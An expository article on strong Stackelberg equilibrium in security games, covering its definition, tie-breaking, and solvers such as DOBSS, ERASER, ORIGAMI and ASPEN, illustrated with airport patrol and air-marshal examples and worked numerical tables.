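# Strong Stackelberg equilibrium as a defence strategy: how it is computed and why it can perform poorly

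## Security games and the advantage of committing first

In game theory, a security game is a contest between a defender, who has fewer guards than places to protect, and an attacker, who chooses one place to strike. The attacker can predict a fixed rota, so the defender randomises where she posts her guards. The most common way to choose the odds is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Roughly, it is the best set of odds she can fix in advance, given that the attacker will learn them, pick the target that suits him best, and break any tie in her favour. Airport police and air marshals in the United States have used it to draw up schedules.

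An airport with eight terminals and three bomb-sniffing dogs has at least five terminals without a dog at any moment. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, presented a scheduling system for Los Angeles International Airport. It starts from this shortage, which adversaries can exploit by watching the patrols and finding a pattern. Drawing lots every morning removes the pattern, but the airport must still decide how often each terminal should be covered. Equal odds are rarely right, because terminals differ both in how much harm an attack there would do and in how much an attacker wants to hit them.

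### Targets, coverage and payoffs

The terminals are the targets and the patrol units are the defender's resources. A pure strategy is one placement of the units, and there are 56 ways to choose three terminals out of eight. A mixed strategy gives each placement a probability. The attacker cares about each target's coverage, the probability that a guard protects it. If a defender of three targets guards the first two on half of all days and the last two on the other half, the coverages are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. At the airport, each unit guards one terminal, so the defender can work with eight coverages instead of 56 probabilities. The coverages add up to three when every unit is on duty at a different terminal.

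In the standard model the outcome depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether a guard is there. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe each target with four payoffs, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for a player: the defender's payoff if the target is covered, her payoff if it is uncovered, and the same pair for the attacker. They require only that a guard at the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If target $t$ has coverage $c_t$, the defender's expected payoff from an attack there is

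$$U_d(t) = c_t\,U_d^{c}(t) + (1-c_t)\,U_d^{u}(t),$$

where the superscripts stand for covered and uncovered. The attacker's expected payoff has the same form with his own two numbers.

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, modelled the airport as a game of pirates and treasure for experiments with human players. Three pirates guard eight doors, one for each Los Angeles terminal. One of the four sets of payoffs they used is as follows.

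| Door | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 9 | −4 | 4 | −8 |
| 3 | 5 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 6 | −3 | 3 | −6 |
| 5 | 7 | −3 | 4 | −5 |
| 6 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 10 | −4 | 5 | −7 |
| 8 | 3 | −3 | 2 | −7 |

Suppose the defender gives every door the same coverage, 3/8. The attacker's expected payoff from attacking door 7 is then 5/8 × 10 − 3/8 × 4 = 4.75, more than from any other door. Attacking door 7 is therefore his best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does. The defender's expected payoff from that attack is −2.5.

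A more cautious defender might ignore the attacker's preferences and prepare for an attack on whichever door would hurt her most. The maximin strategy makes this worst case as good as possible. For these payoffs, Pita and colleagues calculate that it guarantees her −1.62 wherever the attack comes. But it puts more than a third of all her guarding on doors 1 and 8, with coverage of 0.56 and 0.59, and at that coverage an attacker would on average lose by going to either. It leaves door 3 unguarded because she loses only 1 from a theft there. An attacker who pursues his own payoff therefore takes the certain 5 behind door 3.

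Such caution would be right in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the attacker's favourite target is then always the one that hurts the defender most. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in a two-player game of this kind, the highest payoff a player can guarantee herself equals the lowest to which her opponent can hold her, so maximin play, equilibrium play and optimal commitment all give her the same payoff. One of the other payoff sets in the pirate experiment is zero-sum, and its maximin and strong Stackelberg coverage are the same for every door.

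Real security problems are seldom zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the deployed applications are not, citing earlier work which explains that an attacker also weighs the cost of mounting the attack and its propaganda value, neither of which need matter much to the defender. In the table, an attack on an unguarded door 1 gains the attacker 1 and the defender loses 5, while at door 3 the attacker gains 5 and the defender loses 1. A defender who knows this can deliberately leave some targets exposed to steer the attacker towards places where she minds an attack less, but she has to let him see what she is doing.

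### What commitment adds

A small game from the same 2010 article shows the advantage of committing first. The leader chooses row a or b, and the follower chooses column c or d. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at once, the leader should play a, which pays her 1 more than b in either column. The follower can work this out, so he plays c, his better column against a. The pair (a, c) is a Nash equilibrium because each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. It is the only one in this game, and the leader gets 2. Both players would do better at (b, d), but they can't reach it because the follower has no reason to trust the leader to play b.

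If the leader commits to b before the follower moves, he sees this and chooses d, and she gets 3. She loses 1 by playing the poorer row but gains 2 because he switches columns. The commitment has to bind her, and he has to see it. Conitzer (2016) uses a nearly identical game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* to show that merely announcing the poorer row achieves nothing, because the leader would want to switch back whatever the follower did, and the follower would expect this.

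The leader can do better still by committing to odds. If she plays a with probability $p$, the follower gets $p$ from column c and $2(1-p)$ from column d, so he prefers d as long as $p$ is below two thirds. At an even mix, c gives him 0.5 and d gives him 1, so he plays d and she averages 3.5. The gain depends on his knowing the odds but not the outcome. If she tossed a coin in public and committed to the result, he would answer a with c and b with d, and she would average 2.5, less than she gets from committing to b alone. The condition fits police work reasonably well, since someone who has watched an airport for months may know how often the dogs visit a terminal but not where they will be on Tuesday.

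While the follower chooses d, the leader's payoff is $3+p$, so she wants $p$ to be as high as possible. The limit is two thirds, where her payoff reaches 11/3, about 3.67. But at exactly two thirds, c and d give the follower the same payoff, so she gets 11/3 only if he breaks the tie by choosing d. If he chooses c, she gets 5/3, which is less than the 2 she would have had without committing. She can protect herself by setting $p$ slightly lower. With $p$ at 0.66, he strictly prefers d, which gives him 0.68 rather than 0.66, and she gets 3.66. This protects her while lowering her payoff by less than 0.01, provided that he notices a difference of 0.02.

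Ties like this one arise in almost every game where the leader's best commitment is mixed. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. It is either a pure strategy to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixed strategy at which the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. Mixing leads to ties because, as in the small game, a leader who gains by shifting her odds keeps shifting them until the follower is indifferent between two responses.

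The value of commitment varies from game to game. *On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) measures it, separating what a player gains by committing to a single action from what she gains by committing to odds. In the game above, committing to a single action raises her payoff from 2 to 3, and committing to odds can add as much as another two thirds. In a zero-sum game, the best mixed commitment leaves her payoff unchanged. Committing to a single action can make her worse off. If she announces "rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors, her opponent can win by playing paper.

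If the leader can commit to a mixed strategy and the follower breaks ties in her favour, she never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium. She could commit to her equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium reply would still be among his best responses. If he picks the best response she likes most, she gets at least her Nash payoff, and an optimal commitment does at least as well. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a version that compares the whole range of payoffs the leader may end up with, so the advantage of leading doesn't depend only on favourable tie-breaking.

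Commitment also means the attacker needs to know less, which Korzhyk and colleagues suggest may be one reason practitioners chose it. In a simultaneous game, he must predict the defender's odds, which requires knowing what she values. Once she has committed, he only needs to observe the odds and choose what is best for him. In either case, the defender still has to know his payoffs, or at least have a decent estimate of them.

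### From duopoly to airport patrols

The idea comes from the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm fixes its output first and its rival observes this and adjusts. The first firm can profit because it can no longer back down. In 1978 George Leitmann distinguished between two versions of the solution, which later writers named strong and weak. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour in the strong version and against the leader in the weak one. According to Pita and colleagues, the strong version is usually preferred because it always exists, while the weak one may not. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute the best mixed strategy to commit to, which made the concept usable for concrete numerical problems.

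Security agencies soon began using these games. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program the airport's police have used since August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. In 2009, the Federal Air Marshal Service began using a related program, IRIS, to decide which flights carry marshals. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues), a survey of the field's first decade, covers both programs as well as applications to ports, wildlife reserves and fare inspection on trains.

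### What the defender has to assume

DOBSS, the solver inside ARMOR, computes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium for the eight doors. It leaves doors 1 and 6 unguarded and spreads the three guards over the other six, with coverage from 0.27 at door 8 to 0.61 at door 7. The defender's predicted value, which is her payoff according to the calculation, is 0.38. This is much better than the −2.5 from equal odds or the −1 from the maximin strategy against an attacker who pursues his own payoff. Her realised value, the payoff she actually gets, depends on whether four assumptions about the attacker hold.

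The commitment works as intended only if the attacker sees it. The defender sets the coverage of the six guarded doors so that attacking any of them gives the attacker an expected payoff of about 1.38, but he can know this only if he knows the coverage. An attacker who has watched for only three mornings, or not at all, has to guess the coverage and choose a door based on that guess.

The attacker has to choose a best response. Doors 1 and 6 would give him 1 instead of 1.38, a difference that a person could easily overlook or not care about. If he chooses door 1, the defender loses 5.

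The predicted payoff also depends on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favour. All six guarded doors are equally good for him, but the defender's expected payoff is 0.38 only if he chooses door 7. It is −0.96 at door 2 and −4.56 at door 8.

The attacker's payoffs also have to be the ones the defender assumed. Suppose an unguarded door 8 is worth 4 to him instead of 3. Attacking it then gives him an expected payoff of about 2.1, well above what he would get from any other door. He therefore attacks door 8 with no tie to break, and the defender's expected payoff is again −4.56.

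## How the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is defined and solved

The definition of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium specifies what the attacker sees, how he chooses and how he breaks ties, but the defender has to supply his payoffs as data before she can compute the equilibrium.

### Strong and weak equilibrium

To know that one set of odds is her best, the defender has to predict what the attacker would do against every other set she could have chosen. The definition therefore pairs her coverage with a response function, a rule that gives the attacker's target for each possible coverage. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, set three conditions:

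1. Whatever the coverage, the rule gives a best response for the attacker.
2. If several targets tie as best responses, it gives the one where an attack leaves the defender best off.
3. As long as the attacker follows this rule, no other coverage gives the defender a higher expected payoff.

Condition 1 holds even for odds the defender never uses, which rules out empty threats. An attacker might threaten to strike her most valuable terminal unless she leaves another one open. If he would do worse by striking it once she has fixed her odds, he has no reason to follow through, so she can ignore the threat.

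Write $\mathbf{c}$ for the full list of coverages, and $U_a(t,\mathbf{c})$ and $U_d(t,\mathbf{c})$ for the attacker's and the defender's expected payoffs from an attack on target $t$. The attack set contains every target that ties for the attacker's highest expected payoff:

$$\Gamma(\mathbf{c})=\{\,t : U_a(t,\mathbf{c})\ge U_a(t',\mathbf{c})\ \text{for every target } t'\,\}.$$

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, use this set to write the strong and weak forms side by side:

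$$f_{\text{strong}}(\mathbf{c})\in\arg\max_{t\in\Gamma(\mathbf{c})}U_d(t,\mathbf{c}),\qquad f_{\text{weak}}(\mathbf{c})\in\arg\min_{t\in\Gamma(\mathbf{c})}U_d(t,\mathbf{c}).$$

The two definitions differ only in the tie-breaking rule. The attacker never needs to randomise. Once he knows the defender's probabilities, each target has a fixed expected payoff for him, so if a mix of targets is optimal, each target in the mix is also optimal.

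### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, with these payoffs:

| | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| Target 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The guard stands at target 1 with probability $c$ and at target 2 otherwise. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| Target attacked | Attacker | Defender |
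|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3-4c$ | $6c-5$ |
| 2 | $2c-1$ | $-c$ |

The defender's choice of $c$ determines which of the two formulas in the last column applies, so she can't simply maximise one of them. The method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006 avoids this problem by fixing the attacker's choice in advance. For each target, it finds the best coverage for the defender among those that make attacking that target a best response for the attacker. It then selects the coverage that gives the defender the highest payoff.

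Target 1 is a best response for the attacker when $3-4c \ge 2c-1$, that is, when $c \le 2/3$. The defender's payoff from an attack there rises with $c$, so her best choice in this case is $c = 2/3$, which gives her −1.

Target 2 is a best response for the attacker when $c$ is at least 2/3. The defender's payoff from an attack there falls as $c$ rises, because the guard is then at target 1 more often. She therefore chooses the smallest allowed value, again $c = 2/3$, and gets −2/3.

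Since −2/3 is better than −1, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is $c = 2/3$ with an attack on target 2. The attacker expects 1/3 from either target. Both calculations give the same probabilities, so the difference between −2/3 and −1 comes entirely from which target he attacks.

### Why the weak form may not exist

The same game shows what goes wrong when ties go against the defender. Her payoff depends on $c$ like this:

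| Coverage of target 1 | Attacker's best response | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Target 1 | −1.40 |
| 0.66 | Target 1 | −1.04 |
| 2/3 | Either | −1 or −2/3 |
| 0.67 | Target 2 | −0.67 |
| 0.70 | Target 2 | −0.70 |
| 1 | Target 2 | −1 |

If the attacker picks target 1 at the tie, a coverage of exactly 2/3 gives the defender −1. A coverage of 0.67 gives her −0.67, and 0.667 gives her −0.667. Her payoff approaches −2/3 as the coverage falls towards 2/3, but never reaches it. She therefore has no best coverage, and the game has no weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

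The strong form avoids this in every game with a finite number of actions. For each target, the coverages that make it a best response form a region, which includes the edge where the target ties with another. The defender's expected payoff from an attack on that target varies continuously across the region, so it reaches a maximum somewhere in it, possibly on the edge. Every coverage has at least one best response, so at least one region isn't empty. Because there are finitely many targets, one of these maximums is the highest overall. Under the weak rule, a tie counts only for the tied target that is worst for the defender, so the regions of the other tied targets lose that part of their edge, which is often where the defender's payoff is highest.

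Some games do have a weak equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, targets that tie for the attacker also tie for the defender, so the strong and weak forms coincide. Where a weak equilibrium exists, it guarantees the defender its value, because an attacker who breaks ties differently leaves the defender at least as well off. Guo and colleagues point out that the strong form offers no such guarantee. Korzhyk and colleagues regard the favourable tie-break as a technical device "merely to make the optimal solution well defined", rather than as a prediction about attackers.

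### One linear program for each target

With more targets, the calculation for each target $t^*$ becomes a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the limits are linear. For a defender with $m$ guards, each able to stand at any one target, it reads:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & U_d(t^*,\mathbf{c})\\ \text{subject to}\quad & U_a(t^*,\mathbf{c})\ge U_a(t,\mathbf{c})\ \text{ for every target } t,\\ & 0\le c_t\le 1\ \text{ for every target } t,\qquad \textstyle\sum_t c_t\le m.\end{aligned}$$

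The inequality in the second line makes $t^*$ a best response. Those in the last line require each coverage to be a probability and limit the total coverage to the number of guards. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues prove that the defender can achieve any coverages within these limits by randomizing over placements of her guards.

Some of these programs have no solution, because no coverage makes the target a best response. In the game of pirates and treasure, an attacker can get at most 1 from door 1 or door 6. To make either door his best response, the defender would have to reduce his payoff at each of the other six doors to 1 or less. That takes 3.25 guards, and she has three. The programs for the other six doors all return the same coverage that DOBSS found. They differ only in the defender's payoff, which is highest if the attacker goes to door 7.

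A game with $n$ targets needs at most $n$ linear programs, each of which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, note that no fundamentally easier method can exist, because solving zero-sum games, a special case, is already as hard as linear programming. Simultaneous play is harder to solve in general. *Open problem* (2026), a short paper on equilibria in security games, notes that finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. A leader who commits also doesn't have to worry about which of several equilibria her opponent has in mind, because the game has a single optimal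 value for her.

### Why the best coverage ties several targets

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala illustrate the method with a game in which the leader has three rows and the follower three columns. The leader's mixed strategies form a triangle, with a pure strategy at each corner. The follower's best response is always the column that matches the row she plays most often, so the triangle splits into three regions that meet at its centre. Her payoff is linear within each region, so it reaches its maximum on the region's edge. Her best commitment is an even mix of two rows, on the line between two regions, where the follower has two best responses.

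When guards are scarce, the solution to a security game tends to make several targets equally attractive to the attacker. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues observe that extra coverage outside the attack set doesn't change either player's payoff, since the attacker wasn't going there anyway. If the pirates give all eight doors a coverage of 3/8, the attacker strictly prefers door 7. Door 1 then has more coverage than it needs to keep him away, and the defender can move some of the excess to door 7. Raising door 7's coverage to 0.42 improves her payoff from an attack there from −2.5 to about −1.96, but makes door 2 just as attractive to him. She then has to raise the coverage of both doors together, then of three, and so on, until she runs out of guards with six doors tied.

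This process uses only the attacker's payoffs. One of the algorithms in the same paper finds an optimal coverage without the defender's payoffs, by making the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. This works when guards can stand anywhere and always help the defender and hurt the attacker. The defender's payoffs then matter only for determining which of the targets tied for the attacker's best payoff she would prefer him to attack.

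In the game with two targets, suppose that an attack on an unguarded target 1 gives the defender a payoff of −50 instead of −5. The equilibrium coverage is still 2/3, and her predicted payoff is still −2/3, because the equilibrium assumes that the attacker chooses target 2. If he chooses target 1, which is just as good for him, her expected payoff is −16.

### The small adjustment

The usual defence of the strong form is that the leader can protect herself with a small shift in odds, as in the game with rows and columns. In the game with two targets, suppose the defender raises $c$ from 2/3 to 0.67. Target 2 is then worth 0.34 to the attacker and target 1 only 0.32, so he strictly prefers target 2. The change lowers her payoff by about 0.003. Any small increase in $c$ lowers her payoff by the size of the increase and opens a gap six times as large between his two payoffs.

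Von Stengel and Zamir had analysed such adjustments for leadership games in general. Guo and colleagues credit Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues with first making the claim explicitly for security games. They wrote that the leader can "often" bring about the favourable outcome in this way. Later papers used the argument to support the strong form in many kinds of security games, including some that limit how guards can move between targets, where the argument can fail.

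The defender's loss from this adjustment depends on the payoffs and on how large a difference the attacker needs before he reacts. To draw him to door 7 in the pirate game, the defender has to guard that door slightly less and the other five tied doors slightly more. If she moves one percentage point of coverage from door 7 and spreads it evenly over the other five, door 7 becomes about 0.15 better for him than any other door. This lowers her payoff by 0.12, almost a third of her predicted value of 0.38. If the attacker reliably noticed a difference of 0.015, she would lose only a tenth as much.

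### Several types of attacker

The defender often doesn't know which kind of attacker she faces. A Bayesian Stackelberg game models this with a list of attacker types, each with its own payoffs and probability. She chooses one set of odds for all of them, and each type plays its own best response. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) still assumes, "as is customary in the literature", that every type breaks ties in the leader's favour.

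Suppose that half of all attackers in the game with two targets have the payoffs given above. The other half are bolder and get 5 rather than 3 from an unguarded target 1. A bolder attacker prefers target 1 until $c$ reaches 3/4. The method of one program per target now needs one program for each combination of choices:

| Original type attacks | Bolder type attacks | Possible when | Best coverage of target 1 | Defender's payoff |
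|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $c \le 2/3$ | 2/3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | $2/3 \le c \le 3/4$ | 3/4 | −0.625 |
| 2 | 2 | $c \ge 3/4$ | 3/4 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | Never | None | None |

The defender should guard target 1 three quarters of the time. If only one attacker in ten were of the bolder type, she would do better to guard it two thirds of the time again and accept that the bolder type attacks target 1, where she loses more. Her payoff would then be −0.7.

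The Harsanyi transformation is a standard way for a defender to turn a game with several opponent types into one with a single opponent. Each of that opponent's actions specifies what every type would do, so $L$ types and $Q$ targets produce $Q^L$ actions. Two types and two targets produce four, and five types and eight targets produce 32,768.

### DOBSS

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced DOBSS to avoid writing out that list. The name stands for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. It puts the defender's problem and every type's problem into one program:

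$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x,q,a}\quad & \sum_{l}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p^l R^l_{ij}\,x_i\,q^l_j\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i x_i=1,\quad x_i\ge 0,\\ & \textstyle\sum_j q^l_j=1,\quad q^l_j\in\{0,1\},\\ & 0\le a^l-\textstyle\sum_i C^l_{ij}x_i\le (1-q^l_j)M.\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_i$ is the probability that the defender uses guard placement $i$, and $p^l$ is the probability that she faces an attacker of type $l$. When she uses placement $i$ and type $l$ attacks target $j$, her payoff is $R^l_{ij}$ and the attacker's is $C^l_{ij}$. The variable $q^l_j$ is 1 if type $l$ attacks target $j$ and 0 otherwise. The top line is the defender's expected payoff over types and placements.

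The constraints on $x$ require her odds to be probabilities that add up to 1. Those on $q$ require each type to attack exactly one target. The last line ensures that this target is a best response. Its left half requires $a^l$ to be at least as large as type $l$'s expected payoff from every target. $M$ is a very large number, so the right half allows any gap between $a^l$ and his expected payoff from a target he doesn't attack. For the target he does attack, $1-q^l_j$ is zero, so his expected payoff must equal $a^l$, and no other target can give him more.

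In the example with two types, at $c = 3/4$, the original attacker expects 0.5 from target 2 and nothing from target 1. His $a^l$ is therefore 0.5, and the gap of 0.5 at target 1 is allowed because he doesn't attack it. The bolder attacker expects 0.5 from both targets, so the constraints allow him to attack either. The program selects target 1 for him because the defender gets −0.5 there and −0.75 at target 2. It needs no separate rule to break ties in the defender's favour, because it maximises her payoff over the attackers' choices as well as her own.

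One obstacle remains, which is that the objective multiplies two unknowns, $x_i$ and $q^l_j$. DOBSS replaces each product with a single new variable, $z^l_{ij}=x_iq^l_j$, and adds constraints to keep the new variables consistent:

- For each type, the values of $z$ add up to 1, and none of them, nor their sum for any one placement, exceeds 1.
- All of this probability falls on the target that the type attacks.
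- Adding up $z$ over the targets gives the same odds of each placement for every type.

Without the last of these, the solution could use a different patrol for each type, although the defender has to set her probabilities before she knows which type she faces. The best-response constraint is the same, except that sums of $z$ replace $x$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers.

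Paruchuri and colleagues prove that treating the types separately does not change the solution. A combination of attacks is a best response for the single transformed opponent exactly when each attack in it is a best response for its own type. If any type could do better by switching attacks, changing that one attack would improve the combination.

Commercial software solves such programs by branch and bound. It fixes the yes-or-no variables one at a time and drops a branch of possibilities as soon as the best payoff that branch could yield is below one already found. In the worst case it still has to go through all $Q^L$ combinations, but in practice it skips most of them, and each step involves a fairly small linear program. The older method has to solve a separate program for every combination, and each of those programs has $Q^L$ constraints.

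To measure the difference, the researchers generated random games in which a security robot patrols houses and a robber picks one to rob. They averaged 20 games for each setting and stopped any run after 30 minutes. With two houses and 14 types of robber, the older method took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the older method could solve games with no more than five types in the time allowed, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types within 400 seconds. In a game of that size, the 14 types' choices of house can be combined in about 268 million ways, but DOBSS needs only 56 yes-or-no variables.

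The best Nash equilibrium was as good for the defender as the optimal commitment in games with two or three houses, but almost 8 percent worse on average with four. An earlier approximate method, ASAP, was almost as fast as DOBSS, but in about a fifth of the games with seven houses it wrongly reported that no solution existed.

### Why several types make the problem hard

DOBSS could handle more types than earlier methods, but its running time still grew exponentially with the number of types. With seven houses, it solved almost no game with more than eight types within 30 minutes. Conitzer and Sandholm had proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for a huge range of problems for which nobody has found one. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that the problem is also NP-hard for games with three players.

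The same odds may steer one type towards a harmless target and another towards a dangerous one, so the defender has to decide which types to prioritise. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala show how hard this choice can be by turning a network of points and links into a game. Each point becomes a follower type, and the leader can't get two linked types both to act as she would like. Finding her best commitment then means finding the largest set of points with no links between them, which is an NP-hard problem.

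Finding a nearly optimal strategy is not much easier. A defender could pick one attacker type at random and compute her best mixed strategy against that type alone. With ten equally likely types and no negative payoffs for her, this gives her on average at least a tenth of the optimal payoff. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better fraction as the number of types grows, even if each type has only two actions. If she has no probabilities for the types and wants to maximize her payoff against the worst type for her, no polynomial-time method can guarantee her any fraction of the optimum, again unless P = NP.

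DOBSS also needs a full list of the defender's placements, however many types there are. The airport police had roughly 800 placements to consider, but ten guards and 100 targets give about 17 trillion.

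## Solving and approximating the equilibrium in large games

A defender with 25 guards and 3,000 targets has more than 10<sup>60</sup> possible placements, far too many for any computer to list. Air marshals face problems of this kind, since US airlines fly about 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues tested DOBSS on much smaller games. With five guards and 20 targets, which give 15,504 placements, it took almost five minutes on average, and it ran out of memory on larger games.

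### Coverage instead of placements

Most of the detail in that list does not affect the result, because two mixed strategies with the same coverage give both players the same expected payoffs. For 100 targets, the defender needs only 100 coverage probabilities, however many guards she has, and 400 numbers describe both players' payoffs.

ERASER, a solver from the same 2009 paper, works directly with coverage. It combines the linear programs for the separate targets into a single mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for each target to show whether the attacker chooses it. It solved the games with 20 targets in 0.002 seconds, and games with 3,000 targets and 25 guards in about 13 minutes. The gain was modest for the dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, where the solving time fell from 0.94 seconds to 0.23.

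### ORIGAMI

The paper's fastest method, ORIGAMI, needs only the attacker's payoffs and no optimisation software, as long as guards can stand anywhere and always help the defender and hurt the attacker. It starts with the target that the attacker likes best when unguarded, then brings other targets into the attack set one at a time. At each step it adds just enough coverage to keep all of them tied. To hold the attacker's expected payoff from target $t$ down to $x$, the defender needs a coverage of

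$$c_t=\frac{U_a^u(t)-x}{U_a^u(t)-U_a^c(t)}.$$

Sinha and colleagues give an example with two guards and four targets:

| | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Target 2 | 2 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| Target 3 | 4 | −4 | 0 | −3 |
| Target 4 | 10 | −5 | −2 | −10 |

With no guards anywhere, the attacker goes to target 4 for a payoff of 10. Covering it 40 percent of the time reduces this to 4, which is what he could get at target 3. From there the defender has to cover both, until target 2 becomes just as attractive, and so on:

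| Attacker's best payoff | Target 4 | Target 3 | Target 2 | Target 1 | Guards used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

In the last step, no targets are left to add, so ORIGAMI spreads the remaining 0.86 of a guard over all four in the proportions that keep them equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's predicted value is −0.5, assuming the attacker chooses target 1. If he chose target 4, which is equally good for him, she would get −4.67.

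With only one guard, ORIGAMI would spread it over the other three targets and leave target 1 unguarded, because bringing in target 1 takes 1.14 guards. With three guards, it would stop because target 1 reaches full coverage. The attacker then gets −1 there whatever else the defender does, so about 0.14 of a guard goes unused.

No other coverage gives the defender a higher payoff. To do better, she would have to raise the coverage of the target the attacker chooses. If all her guards are in use, that takes coverage away from another tied target, which he would then attack instead. If a target already has full coverage, raising the coverage of the others only leads him to attack that one.

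ORIGAMI solved the games with 3,000 targets in seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 guards, it finished in about an hour and a half on a 2009 computer.

### From coverage back to patrols

The defender still has to send each guard somewhere. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues calculated the probability of each placement with another linear program, but its variables are the placements themselves, so it has to list them all again. Tsai, Yin and colleagues needed to avoid this list when planning patrols in city road networks, and in *Urban Security* they developed techniques for doing so, including comb sampling.

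In comb sampling, the defender lays the coverages end to end on a line. In the example with four targets, target 1 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.5, target 2 the next stretch, of length 1/3, and so on up to 2. The defender draws a random number between 0 and 1, then sends one guard to the target at that point and the other to the target 1 further along. With more guards, she continues in steps of 1, like the evenly spaced teeth of a comb. No stretch is longer than 1, so she never sends two guards to the same target.

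| Random number | Guarded targets | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | 1 and 4 | 1/6 |
| 0.50 to 0.83 | 2 and 4 | 1/3 |
| 0.83 to 1 | 3 and 4 | 1/6 |

Adding up the rows for each target gives the coverages of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The method never uses more placements than there are targets, which keeps it fast but also makes the patrols easier to predict. An attacker who sees a guard at target 2 knows that targets 1 and 3 are unguarded. Other mixes of placements with the same coverage would reveal less, but the equilibrium calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

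### Flight schedules and ASPEN

An air marshal who flies out also has to fly back, so one marshal covers several flights and the defender can't set each flight's coverage independently. If a single marshal can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, covering flights 1 and 3 half the time each means covering flight 2 all the time.

Ignoring such limits can produce a solution that no patrol can carry out. In *Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules*, Jain, Kardeş and colleagues describe five flights arranged in a ring. Each of three marshals can take any two neighbouring flights, and no flight may carry more than one marshal. A calculation based only on coverage assigns half a marshal to each of the five neighbouring pairs, which uses two and a half marshals and appears to cover every flight fully. But once two marshals occupy four of the flights, the third has no pair left to take.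 The defender does best by covering each flight with probability 0.8. With the payoffs in the example, full coverage would give her an expected payoff of 1, but she can achieve only −0.2. ERASER-C, the extension of ERASER that the air marshals' program IRIS used, returns the impossible solution here, though it works correctly for round trips, where each pair consists of one departure and one return.

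To get a correct answer for longer tours, a solver has to work with joint schedules, each of which assigns a tour to every marshal. With 100 flights, tours of three flights and ten marshals, there are up to 100,000 tours and more than 10<sup>43</sup> joint schedules. Jain and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard. Their solver, ASPEN, handles it by column generation, a technique that starts with a few joint schedules and adds others only when they would help:

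1. For a given target of attack, ASPEN finds the defender's best odds over the joint schedules it has so far.
2. From this solution, it calculates a price for each flight, which measures how much a little more coverage there would improve the defender's payoff.
3. It then searches for the joint schedule with the best total price. It treats each tour as a path through a network and each marshal as a unit of flow along one path, so it can search all joint schedules without listing them.
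4. If that schedule would improve the defender's payoff, ASPEN adds it and goes back to the first step. Otherwise the current odds are optimal, even over the schedules it never wrote down.

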